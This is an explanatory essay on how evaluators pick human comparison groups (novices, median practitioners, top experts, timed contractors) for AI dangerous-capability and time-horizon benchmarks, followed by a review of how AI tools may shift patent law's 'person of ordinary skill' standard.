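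A short study can overstate or understate the uplift attackers would get with more time. Suppose that after a day, stand-ins score 20 without the model and 35 with it, an uplift of 15 points. If attackers would reach 45 without the model and 50 with it after two months of searching, their uplift is 5 points and the study overstates it by 10. This is likely when the model mainly saves time. If attackers would instead get stuck at 25 without the model but keep solving problems and reach 60 with it, their uplift is 35 points and the study understates it by 20. Evaluators can estimate which case is closer to the truth by giving some participants in both groups much more time.

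#### Motivation

Study participants who stand in for attackers have less reason to care about the outcome than a real attacker, so they may not try as hard. Low effort exaggerates uplift if the model does tedious work that a determined person would do anyway, but it hides uplift if the model's advice is useful only to people who check it, ask follow-up questions and try again.

Gupta and colleagues gave participants a page about the attacker's life and motives and had them write their plans in the first person. A facilitator checked on them and solved technical problems. These measures probably kept people working, but a lone attacker has no facilitator, and reading about someone's obsession doesn't make a participant obsessed. Vaccaro and colleagues note that misuse studies focus on the worst case, a determined bad actor, whereas studies of ordinary AI assistance measure the average gain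 for typical users.

#### Money

In Gupta and colleagues' study, the imaginary attacker had $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios and $75,000 in the nuclear one. Participants planned within these budgets without buying anything, so the study tested how well they could allocate money but not what they could do with it.

An attacker with more money could hire someone with the missing skills. The model would then add less than it does for a student working alone, so the study would overstate uplift. Money could also buy the equipment needed to use the model's advice, so the study would understate uplift. The direction of the error depends on whether the attacker lacks knowledge or resources, so the evaluator should state the assumed budget even if participants spend nothing.

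#### Skill at using AI

The direction of this bias is easier to predict when the control group has no AI tools, because skill with AI then affects only the scores of the group that has the model. Stand-ins who are worse than attackers at using AI would therefore understate uplift, and stand-ins who are better would overstate it. If the control group has an older model, skill with AI affects both groups' scores and the direction is uncertain.

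Paskov and colleagues separate two problems that uneven AI skill can cause. The comparison within the study is unfair if one group happens to contain more experienced users. Even a fair comparison doesn't apply to attackers if their mix of experience differs from that of the participants. Gupta and colleagues tried to give each group a similar share of people at every level of AI experience, which addresses the first problem but not the second.

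To handle differences in participants' AI skill, the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest testing that skill at recruitment, randomising separately within each level of experience, training everyone before the task, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. If everyone is trained, the result applies to people who have had that training, which may be what the evaluator wants. One interviewee distinguished how well people use AI now from how well they would perform if they became much better at it over the next few years. Releasing a model as open weights is permanent, so a developer about to do so needs to know the second and has good reason to train its participants thoroughly.

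### Writing an eligibility rule

An evaluator can turn all this into a written rule before recruiting anyone:

1. Copy out the threshold and mark what it specifies about the person, the outcome and the resources. If it names nobody, state the assumed user and give a reason.
2. Set the floor at the least training that would let someone act on the model's answers in that field.
3. List the routes by which someone could exceed the intended skill, including degrees, jobs, military service and hobbies. Put a number on each, and exclude anyone who exceeds even one.
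4. State how much experience with AI participants need and how to check it.
5. Specify whether people work alone or in a team, and what time and budget the task assumes.
6. Try the rule on awkward imaginary applicants and fix it before recruitment opens.

For OpenAI's novice threshold in biology, the definition might require participants to have passed one to four college courses in microbiology, cell biology or genetics. They would have no completed degree or minor in a life science or medicine, no postgraduate training in any science, at most eight weeks of laboratory work, and no experience growing microorganisms outside a class. They would have used an AI chatbot at least weekly for six months, and they would work alone.

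The numbers are debatable, but this version excludes the doctoral student in physics and would probably exclude the microbiology major too.

The clearest sign of a bad selection rule is a "novice" group that contains trained biologists. This often happens because the rule defines novices by their inexperience in one narrow area, such as work with a particular pathogen. A molecular biologist who has never worked with that pathogen then counts as a novice, despite knowing most of the relevant techniques. The developer may then wrongly conclude that novices gain little from the model.

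An "expert" baseline can mislead if it includes people from the wrong sub-field. Suppose a threshold concerns virologists, but half of the recruited experts are plant ecologists. With search alone, the virologists score 70 on a task and the ecologists score 30, so the group averages 50. A model that scores 55 on its own then "outperforms PhD biologists", though it scores 15 points below the virologists. If the experts use the model, the ecologists may gain as much as novices would, and the study will report their gains as large expert uplift even though they have no expertise in the task.

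People with narrow specialist knowledge are scarce and expensive, which makes it tempting to accept experts from broader or neighbouring fields. Gupta and colleagues accepted graders with a PhD, or advanced progress towards one, in the relevant domain, and preferred, but did not require, a sub-discipline close to the weapon. Graders could also qualify through specific weapons expertise or, for the radiological and nuclear domains, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor. These criteria may be adequate for grading, where several people can check one another, but an expert comparison group needs stricter ones because its members' scores set the standard. If the experts score about the same as novices when both have only a search engine, either the experts come from the wrong field or the task doesn't require their expertise.

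## Setting the expert level when experts differ

Experts in the right sub-field can still score very differently. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected two expert baselines for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one, experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant subjects scored 81.2%. In the other, PhD-level experts scored 69.7%. A developer whose model scores 75% could truthfully report that it outperforms PhD experts or falls short of them, depending on which baseline it used.

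### Choosing a reference point

Suppose ten experts take a test marked out of 100 and score 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 55 and 70. An AI model scores 45 on the same test. The evaluator could compare it with any of these:

| Reference point | Question it answers | Score in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Median practitioner | Does the model beat a typical expert? | 27.5 |
| Mean | Does the model beat randomly chosen experts on average? | 32 |
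| Top tenth | Does the model match people whose skill is scarce even within the field? | Between 55 and 70 |
| Best individual | Can anyone on the panel still do better? | 70 |
| Team | What can several experts achieve together? | Unknown until they work together |
| Best answer per question | Did at least one expert get each answer right? | At least 70 |

The model outscores eight of the ten experts and scores 25 points below the best. "Above the expert average" and "well below the best expert" both describe its score accurately.

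Ten people are also a small sample of a profession. Their scores have a standard deviation of 18.7, which gives a standard error of 5.9 (18.7 divided by the square root of ten). The 95% interval for the mean extends 2.26 standard errors either side of their average of 32, from about 18.6 to 45.4. The average across all such experts could plausibly be as high as the model's score of 45, so the result doesn't clearly put the model above the expert average.

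That conclusion depends on one expert, who scored 70. If that expert had missed the test, the other nine would have averaged 27.8, with an interval from about 17 to 38.5, and the model would have been clearly above the average. The claim that the model beats 80% of experts is no more certain, because eight out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 44% to 97%.

Testing more experts gives a more precise estimate of the average. Forty experts with the same mean and spread would give an interval from 26 to 38. But a larger panel tends to have a higher best score, because it is more likely to include someone exceptional. A panel of three has a 27% chance of including anyone from the top tenth of the field, compared with 96% for a panel of 30.

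The best score also partly reflects luck. If ten equally skilled experts would each get half the questions right in the long run, the highest scorer among them on a 20-question test would typically get about 67%. An evaluator who wants to know how good the best experts are should retest the top scorers on new questions.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found that the usual methods are too weak and too poorly documented to robustly measure differences between people and models. They note that developers still often claim "super-human" performance.

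### Individuals and teams

Evaluators who choose a team as the baseline, as courts sometimes do, must decide how to combine its members' answers. Suppose three experts each get 40% of the questions right, and their errors are statistically independent. At least one will be right on about 78% of the questions, but at least two will be right on only about 35%, so requiring a majority would give the team a lower score than each member gets alone.

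Taking the best answer to each question overstates what a real team could do, because the evaluator uses the answer key to pick the right answer, while a real team has to recognise which member is right. But a team can also do things that no calculation from individual scores will capture, such as noticing a mistake in discussion.

OpenAI reported both an individual and a group baseline in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company gave 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42% and the "consensus expert" 54%. Every model in that comparison scored below both, but a model that scored 48% would have beaten the median expert and not the consensus expert.

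An individual baseline suits a threat in which the model replaces one missing adviser. If the threat involves a group that already has several specialists, the evaluator needs to know what such a group can do together.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known claim that AI models outperform biology experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test's 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

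SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience; the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions, though AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists who helped develop the test as 57. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. The test covers methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful research, but leaves out some of the most hazardous material.

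SecureBio set the human baseline by giving each virologist questions in the areas that person claimed to know best. The virologists had internet access and averaged 22.1%.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Percentile among virologists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th |

SecureBio calculated the percentiles by comparing each virologist with the model on the questions that virologist had answered. This is fairer to the experts than testing them on all of virology, where they would probably have done worse. The results also show how much the experts differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about one and a half times the virologists' average, yet about a quarter of them matched or beat it.

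All three models are now old. The first to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on the text-only questions. The top model's score had more than quadrupled since late 2022, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. By 2026, models behind the frontier could also reach the expert baseline. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open-weight model was roughly level with the experts on the 101 text-only questions, and that other open models did as well or better. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations past o3, so they would probably rank above o3's 94th percentile.

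The phrase "outperforms 94% of virologists" means that o3 scored higher than 94% of the virologists SecureBio tested, each on questions in their own specialty. The 94% is not o3's accuracy, as o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

The virologists were also not a random sample of the profession. SecureBio recruited them through emails and a conference and required at least one year of graduate research, so a doctoral student could qualify. If a threshold concerned virologists with 20 years of experience, a model's percentile among them could be lower.

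The comparison also pairs models with individuals working alone. A few virologists agreed on the correct answer to each question, so those small groups would score 100% by definition. SecureBio infers that leading models are better than individual experts at identifying what experts as a group would conclude. The models' training data may contain the knowledge of many specialists, which no single virologist has. The comparison doesn't show how a model would perform against three virologists who could talk to one another. SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it is unclear which is right.

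The test measures advice, not laboratory work or uplift, and its 22.1% baseline applies only to its own questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports an average human score of 40% on a different set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. A model that scored 35% on both sets would be well above the human baseline on the first and below it on the second.

### When the baseline is time

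Evaluators of software, AI research and cyber skills often measure how long experts take instead of how many answers they get right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the most widely used method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a range of tasks and then tested models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time:

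**Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is how long people take on the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the difference is zero, so the model's chance of success is 50%.

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who had about five years' relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On most tasks, METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others. For each task, t is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which is less affected by a few very slow people than an ordinary average would be.

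Leaving out the failures matters because people failed nearly half of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If the people who failed would have needed more time, the true task lengths are longer and METR underestimates the models. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the humans, although METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move on to easier ones.

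#### Outside contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors, who were skilled but had never worked on that code, took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution needed changes before anyone could use it.

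This choice of expert directly affects the model's time horizon, even though the model solves exactly the same tasks. The formula depends only on the difference between log h and log t, so if the reference people take ten times as long on every task, the time horizon also becomes ten times as long. If maintainers were five times as fast as contractors, a model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a 24-minute horizon based on maintainers' times. If maintainers were 18 times as fast, the horizon would be less than seven minutes.

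Models at the time succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. This baseline is reasonable for judging whether a model could break into an unfamiliar network. It is less suitable for judging whether a model could replace an AI company's own researchers, who know their code as well as the maintainers knew theirs.

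#### Levels and trends

The choice of expert affects the level of the time horizon much more than its trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

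A stable trend helps forecasters somewhat, but a capability threshold depends on the level. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months. Using maintainers instead of contractors would delay that date by roughly 10 to 18 months.

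In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, and that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. A model must therefore improve much more to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks than from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, although both are tenfold increases.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (2026) defines the horizon as the task length at which the model and humans are equally likely to succeed, which makes it extremely sensitive to how well the humans did. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

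#### Longer tasks and fewer measurements

As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which are expensive to time. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Since May, it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Experts both underestimate and overestimate how long tasks take, so their estimates are a poor substitute for timing people. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional expected tasks to take 12.5 hours on average, but analysts needed more than 18. Individual times ranged from 6.5 to 35 hours. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts estimated 1.70 hours for a sample of professional tasks that took 1.37 hours.

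METR's latest update, from November 2026, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

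When no automatic check exists, experts have to grade the work, and they disagree about grades too. METR (2026) showed software maintainers 47 human-written changes that projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. A model with the same approval rate would therefore match accepted human work, even though it would appear to fail about a third of the time.

### Expertise levels for cyber tasks

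AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also classifies cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, using four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten. Models completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task.

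Completing one expert task doesn't make a model equivalent to an expert, who might complete most such tasks. Years of experience are also only a rough guide to skill, as they are in patent cases. AISI's levels would be more informative if it gave the tasks to people with one, five and ten years of experience and reported how many each group completed.

Experience and time measure different kinds of difficulty. An expert may need ten minutes to spot a flaw that an apprentice would never find, while a tedious job may take anyone a day. The tedious job counts as much harder when difficulty is measured by time horizon. Experience level is more relevant if the concern is that a model gives unskilled attackers rare expertise, and time is more relevant if it is how much work the model can do without supervision.

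For its own time horizons, AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%, and limits how much text a model can process on each task. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

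The test is almost too easy to measure those two models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI has only a few human times for these six tasks and acknowledges that other experts could be faster or slower. If the expert were slower on just one or two of them, the horizon credited to a model could be noticeably higher.

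Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. These results are better evidence of what the model can do than another estimate of expert hours would be.

### One scale for people and models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to place people and models on the same scale. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It then added groups of people as if they were models:

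| Level | Example of the people behind it | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Online crowd workers | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | People with or pursuing PhDs, tested outside their own field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | People with or pursuing PhDs, tested in their own field | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts | 2.97 |
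| Top performer | The top player on a benchmark called GeoBench | 4.53 |

On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches a domain expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81. The lab concludes that leading models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. It forecast that they would match the top performer by October 2027, but GPT-5 is now well behind the best models.

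These levels are based on very few people, and most groups have only two to four scores. One of the skilled generalist scores comes from a single computer science student, and one of the top performer scores comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "committee" scores also vary in what they measure. One counts every mathematics problem that at least one of several teams solved, while another is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other.

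The ranking also depends on which benchmarks the lab includes. Its main analysis leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people and have been hard for models. With those included, the average human ranks above the domain expert.

A reader objected to the labels, arguing that models clearly haven't overtaken average people, generalists or experts, because all three groups still have jobs. The reader thought the results showed only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored lower than the models. It had also said that an expert-level score doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work.

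The reply is right about the test results, but the objection to the labels is still valid. "Domain expert" describes the people who took the tests, but readers will naturally think it describes what the model can do. "Matches domain experts on closed-ended technical tests" would be longer but much harder to misunderstand. Employment is a poor test anyway, because a model could be dangerous long before it could do someone's whole job.

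In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to such scales, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. The scale puts about one point between the average human and the generalist, and another between the generalist and the expert, but nothing shows that these steps are equal. The lab's forecast extends a straight line along the scale, so it depends on the steps being equal.

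### Ordinary practitioners or top experts

The case for an ordinary-practitioner standard is that attackers rarely need the best specialist in the world. If a competent virologist could solve their problem, they need one who is willing to help. A model at that level could provide that help to thousands of people at once. A developer that waited until its model beat the best human would add safeguards too late. The median score is also easier to estimate than the best score and depends less on who takes part.

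However, ordinary practitioners may be bad at the task. The average virologist scored 22.1% on SecureBio's test, so a model that matched this score would still be wrong almost four times out of five. If most practitioners fail at a dangerous step, a model that only matches them adds little risk. This is a good reason to require a minimum success rate on the task as well as a comparison with people, but not to compare the model only with the best experts.

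The argument for a top-expert standard is strongest for new threats. Ordinary practitioners may be unable to create these, so a model that beats the median practitioner may still be far from able to help create one. Also, once most models have passed the median, comparing them with it is no longer informative, but evaluators can still measure how far they fall short of top experts.

The best expert's score depends on luck and on how many people the evaluator tests. If that score is the standard, a developer could keep delaying the finding that a model has crossed a threshold by recruiting a higher-scoring expert each time. The top tenth of a large panel, retested on new questions, is a more stable standard. When a threshold concerns how much a model helps experts, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for new biological threats does, top experts are more useful as participants than as a standard.

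Evaluators should use ordinary practitioners as the baseline when the concern is that a model makes existing skills widely available, and top experts when the concern is that it lets people do things that no one can do now. In either case, they should publish every expert's score so that readers can apply a different standard.

In the ten-expert example, a score of 45 neither proves that the model exceeds the average practitioner nor suggests that it falls short. If safeguards depend on that comparison, the developer should apply them while it tests more experts.

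## Whether AI tools raise the ordinary level of skill in patent law

An ordinary practitioner's abilities depend partly on the tools of the field. An ordinary engineer with design software can solve problems that a good engineer with a slide rule could not, but is still considered an ordinary engineer. AI tools raise a harder question because they can propose new combinations of ideas, and obviousness depends on whether a person of ordinary skill would have thought of the combination. If courts assume that this person uses AI, fewer inventions will qualify for patents.

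### The patent office's questions

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began asking the public in 2019 whether AI affects the ordinary level of skill. Some people replied that an AI system is not a "person" and so could not affect the standard. Many others expected it to, though some warned that AI had not yet reached every field. When the office asked about AI and inventorship in 2023, some commenters said that using AI should never make an invention more likely to be obvious. Others wanted the office to treat whatever the AI contributed as obvious, or to presume it was obvious until the applicant proved otherwise.

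The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2024) asked whether AI tools raise the ordinary level of skill, but took no position on this or the related questions it raised. It asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill has to be human and how the office should decide which AI tools are in common use. It also asked how to handle tools whose answers vary from one run to the next and models trained on information newer than the patent application.

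The replies split roughly by industry. *AI Prior Art Is Either Nothing New Or A Red Flag* (Kass, 2024) reported divisions among technology companies, drugmakers and trade groups. Drugmakers have a lot at stake because they rely on patents to justify paying for clinical trials.

### The case for a rising standard

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) makes the fullest case for a rising standard. The association (CCIA), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, points out that engineers today are no more intelligent than engineers in the 18th century but have more education and much better tools, both of which count towards ordinary skill. Computer-aided design raised the ordinary level in the fields that adopted it. CCIA thinks AI had already done the same in some fields by 2024, but it does not want a single rule for all fields.

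The law firm Baker Botts reviewed the comments in *Patent Obviousness In The AI Era* (2025). It reports that the High Tech Inventors Alliance, another technology industry group, also argued that AI will generally raise the level of skill in fields where it improves innovation. It says the engineers' association IEEE agreed, but the reply from IEEE-USA (2024) is more conditional. IEEE-USA agrees that the patent office should take account of AI where it speeds up innovation or makes a field's technology more sophisticated. But it called the large language models of the time "untrustworthy" and wanted examiners to use them cautiously, if at all. The models have improved a great deal in the more than two years since.

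Ni reviews two legal scholars who explain why the law might not need amending. Romm argues that courts need only include the tools a practitioner would have had and assume the practitioner would have had the good sense to use them. Schellekens expects the standard to rise automatically as better AI becomes one of the practitioner's normal tools. This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance what counts as AI or when it has become good enough.

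Ni objects that neither scholar explains how a judge would determine what a person with these tools can do. That is true, but Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found that judges rarely determine this for people without AI either. AI makes this old weakness in the test more serious, because credentials are a poorer measure of a person's abilities when much of the ability comes from a tool.

AI could also widen the range of documents that count. Documents from outside the practitioner's own field count only if they are reasonably pertinent to the problem. CCIA argues that AI makes this requirement easier to meet because it is good at connecting distant subjects. CCIA still expects a challenger to give a reason why the AI would make the connection. For example, a system for modelling semiconductors might well include information about metals, but probably not about making paint.

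The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) argue that faster searching does not give practitioners a reason to search unrelated fields. This seems right when practitioners have to choose where to look, but it is less convincing when they describe a problem to a general-purpose model, which may draw on other fields without being asked.

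### The case against

According to Ni, the biotechnology company Amgen told the USPTO that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill. People cannot learn from data on the scale that AI models do, so a standard that includes this ability no longer describes an ordinary person.

But once most chemists use a model, using one doesn't make a chemist extraordinary. Amgen's argument is stronger if it concerns creativity. The Intellectual Property Owners Association accepts that AI can count as a tool, but says an invention must be obvious to a human mind of ordinary creativity. A microscope lets people see more, but they still do the thinking. If a model proposes the inventive step and a chemist only approves it, the test no longer measures the chemist's creativity.

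PhRMA, the trade association for US drug companies, argued that AI drug discovery was recent and still highly experimental, and that companies use different models in different areas. Designing a new drug may involve one model to generate molecules and another to improve them, so there may be no single tool that the person of ordinary skill should be assumed to use. These are good reasons not to raise the standard for drugs too early, but they would weaken as the tools spread.

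The Innovation Alliance, a coalition of patent owners, objected that the law already presumes the person of ordinary skill has all the relevant prior art, so a tool for finding it adds nothing. The objection holds for search tools but not for a model that predicts how a molecule will behave, because that prediction may not appear in any document. AI can therefore raise the person's ability even though they are already presumed to know the prior art.

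CCIA and IEEE-USA also disagree about whether AI affects what is common knowledge. CCIA thinks AI will make more things common knowledge, as search engines did when they made examples of programming techniques easy to find. IEEE-USA answers "Not at all." It would let the person of ordinary skill search for documents with AI but would not count text that a model generates afterwards. IEEE-USA has the better rule for proving what people knew at a past date, because an answer that nobody had requested before the filing date was not known to anyone, even if a model could have produced it.

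### When a tool becomes ordinary

Most people who favour a rising standard would raise it only once practitioners commonly use the AI tool in question. How common that use has to be depends on what "ordinary" means.

Suppose a field has 100 practitioners, and each can solve 20% of its usual design problems without AI or 60% with it. If 30 of them use AI, the average is 32% and the median is still 20%. If 51 use it, the average rises only to about 40%, but the median jumps to 60%. A court that pictured the typical practitioner would therefore see no change for years and then a sudden one. Averaging everyone's ability would instead show a gradual rise, but to a level of skill that no practitioner in the field has.

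The Intellectual Property Owners Association suggests looking at which AI tools practitioners had access to and frequently used when the inventor applied for the patent. It also suggests borrowing the test for a published document, which is whether interested people could find it with reasonable diligence. The two tests could give different answers for a model that a university posted online and only a few people downloaded. It would pass the test for documents even though almost nobody used it, so frequent use is the better guide to skill.

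CCIA thinks the USPTO can learn what people use from programmes it already runs, in which examiners visit companies and receive technical training from industry. Visits may reveal general habits, but they are weak evidence of what people in one specialty used in a particular month. A dated survey of practitioners would be better evidence.

The legal scholar Villasenor argues against basing the standard on advanced tools that only a small group of inventors can afford. Ni replies that an expensive technique can still be routine, and cites *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), in which the Federal Circuit said that "extensive time, money, and effort" did not stop a technique from being arguably routine. Both points can be right, because using a costly instrument is ordinary in a field where every laboratory buys one, but not in a field where the price keeps most laboratories from buying it. Courts therefore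 need to know how many people use a tool more than what it costs.

### Secret models and data

Even when an entire industry uses AI, its best tools may be secret. Drug companies usually keep their models and training data confidential, and the law assumes that the person of ordinary skill has access only to what was public. Ni argues that this could make the standard too low. If a company's private model finds a molecule easily but public models would not, the molecule looks surprising to the person of ordinary skill even though it was routine for the industry, and the company could get a patent because it had better data.

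Most commentators fear the opposite, and this is a good reason to doubt that AI will push the standard in only one direction. But secrecy isn't always unfair to the public. If only one company can find the molecule, others would not have found it soon, and the patent may give the public something new. The problem is greatest when many companies have similar private tools, because each would consider the discovery routine but nobody could cite the tools to show that it was.

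Truong, another scholar in Ni's review, would require applicants to disclose their use of AI so that examiners can learn what is normal. Examiners currently have little information about this. Ni cites research that found few patents held by AI-based drug companies mention AI. The USPTO can demand information it needs to judge an application, but its director said in 2024 that it would not introduce a general duty to disclose AI use. Any disclosure important enough to affect the decision would also become public when the office granted the patent, and companies that license models from others may have signed contracts that forbid them to reveal how the models work.

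Other scholars would avoid the problem by assuming that the person of ordinary skill has only an uncreative AI model already described in the prior art. Ni objects that this conflicts with *KSR*, which credits the person with ordinary creativity. The assumption could also set the standard well below normal practice.

### Redefining the person

Several scholars think judges will not be able to adapt the existing person of ordinary skill and would define a new one.

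Traficonte and Armstrong want a team to be the normal standard, and suggest adding AI to the team once the AI is capable enough. This would suit work that already combines specialists with software. Ni expects a team standard to make little difference, because courts can already allow for several disciplines. Teams also have communication problems that are hard to measure. The proposal's main advantage is that it makes a court describe each member's role, including the AI's.

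Abbott expects machines to do more and more of the inventing, so he would eventually replace the skilled person with a machine. He proposes testing whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention independently. If it can do so without undue experimentation, the invention is more likely to be obvious.

Testing a machine would replace much of the guesswork about a hypothetical person with a result that others could check. The court would still have to choose the machine, the data and the number of attempts, and each choice could decide the case. Ni adds that a machine limited to public data may fail to reproduce an invention that companies with private data would find easy.

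Reinbold prefers a person with ordinary skill in AI. The court would ask whether that person would have started with the same algorithm and data as the inventor, would have had reason to modify the algorithm to reach the invention, and could reasonably have expected it to work. This test gives people credit for the skilled work of choosing data and setting up models. However, the court would be judging the method of inventing, and under the patent statute, how someone made an invention cannot count against its patentability. Whether a molecule deserves a patent should not depend on how ingenious the model used to discover it was.

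Gurgula proposes giving the skilled person the best available AI. The idea comes from an English case, reported in 1989, about Genentech's patent on human growth hormone. The court credited a hypothetical team with "the best available equipment" and asked whether it could have reached the solution without more inventive thinking than the law permits. Under this standard, courts don't have to work out which AI model is average, and applicants can't get patents for results that anyone could have bought.

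The English court gave the team better equipment but kept a limit on its inventiveness. Separating the two is easy with ordinary laboratory equipment such as a centrifuge, but much harder with an AI model, which may itself supply the inventive thinking. Gurgula's proposal therefore raises the new question of how much of the model's contribution should count towards the limit.

Ni objects to using the best AI model as the standard, mainly because US law requires only ordinary skill. Judges would also have to identify which model was best at a past date, perhaps after several major advances since then. The company that owned that model would be at a disadvantage, since the model's outputs would be the easiest to call obvious.

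### Keeping models from each date

Haque, Rose and DeSetto propose a way to establish what AI could do at a given time. The USPTO would keep generative AI models, "perhaps indexed by month, year, or even day". An examiner would give the problem to the model from the relevant date and use its answer as a proxy for what an ordinary practitioner could have obtained from a commercial system.

Without such an archive, an examiner might use a model whose training data describes the invention. Suppose an inventor applies for a patent in March 2025 and the application becomes public in September 2026. A model trained in 2027 may have that application in its training data. If it does, the model's ability to suggest the invention is not evidence of what people could have done in March 2025.

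The Intellectual Property Owners Association would exclude such a model. It wants proof that the model was available before the filing date and that neither its training data nor any information it used to produce the answer came later. This is hard to prove because a developer may not publish its training data, and a model with web access can pick up new information after training.

CCIA disagrees with relying on one dated model. It thinks the USPTO should generally treat AI as a trend towards higher skill instead of citing a particular system's output. It also considers the age of the training data irrelevant, and would ask whether the system was in use and its output was public by the critical date.

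CCIA is right that one model's answer does not represent a field, because practitioners use different models, word questions differently and reject some answers. But a general trend is too vague to decide a particular case, and it gives the applicant nothing specific to challenge. An archived model would be better evidence if several practitioners who had not seen the invention wrote the questions, because an examiner who already knows the solution can easily ask a question that leads the model to it.

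### When answers vary

AI models can give different answers to the same question, and Ni thinks this makes it hard to say what a person using them could achieve. CCIA replies that nobody can predict the next roll of a die, but everyone knows it will not be a seven. It argues that the relevant question is whether the model's suggestions are likely to work, even if nobody can predict which one will come next.

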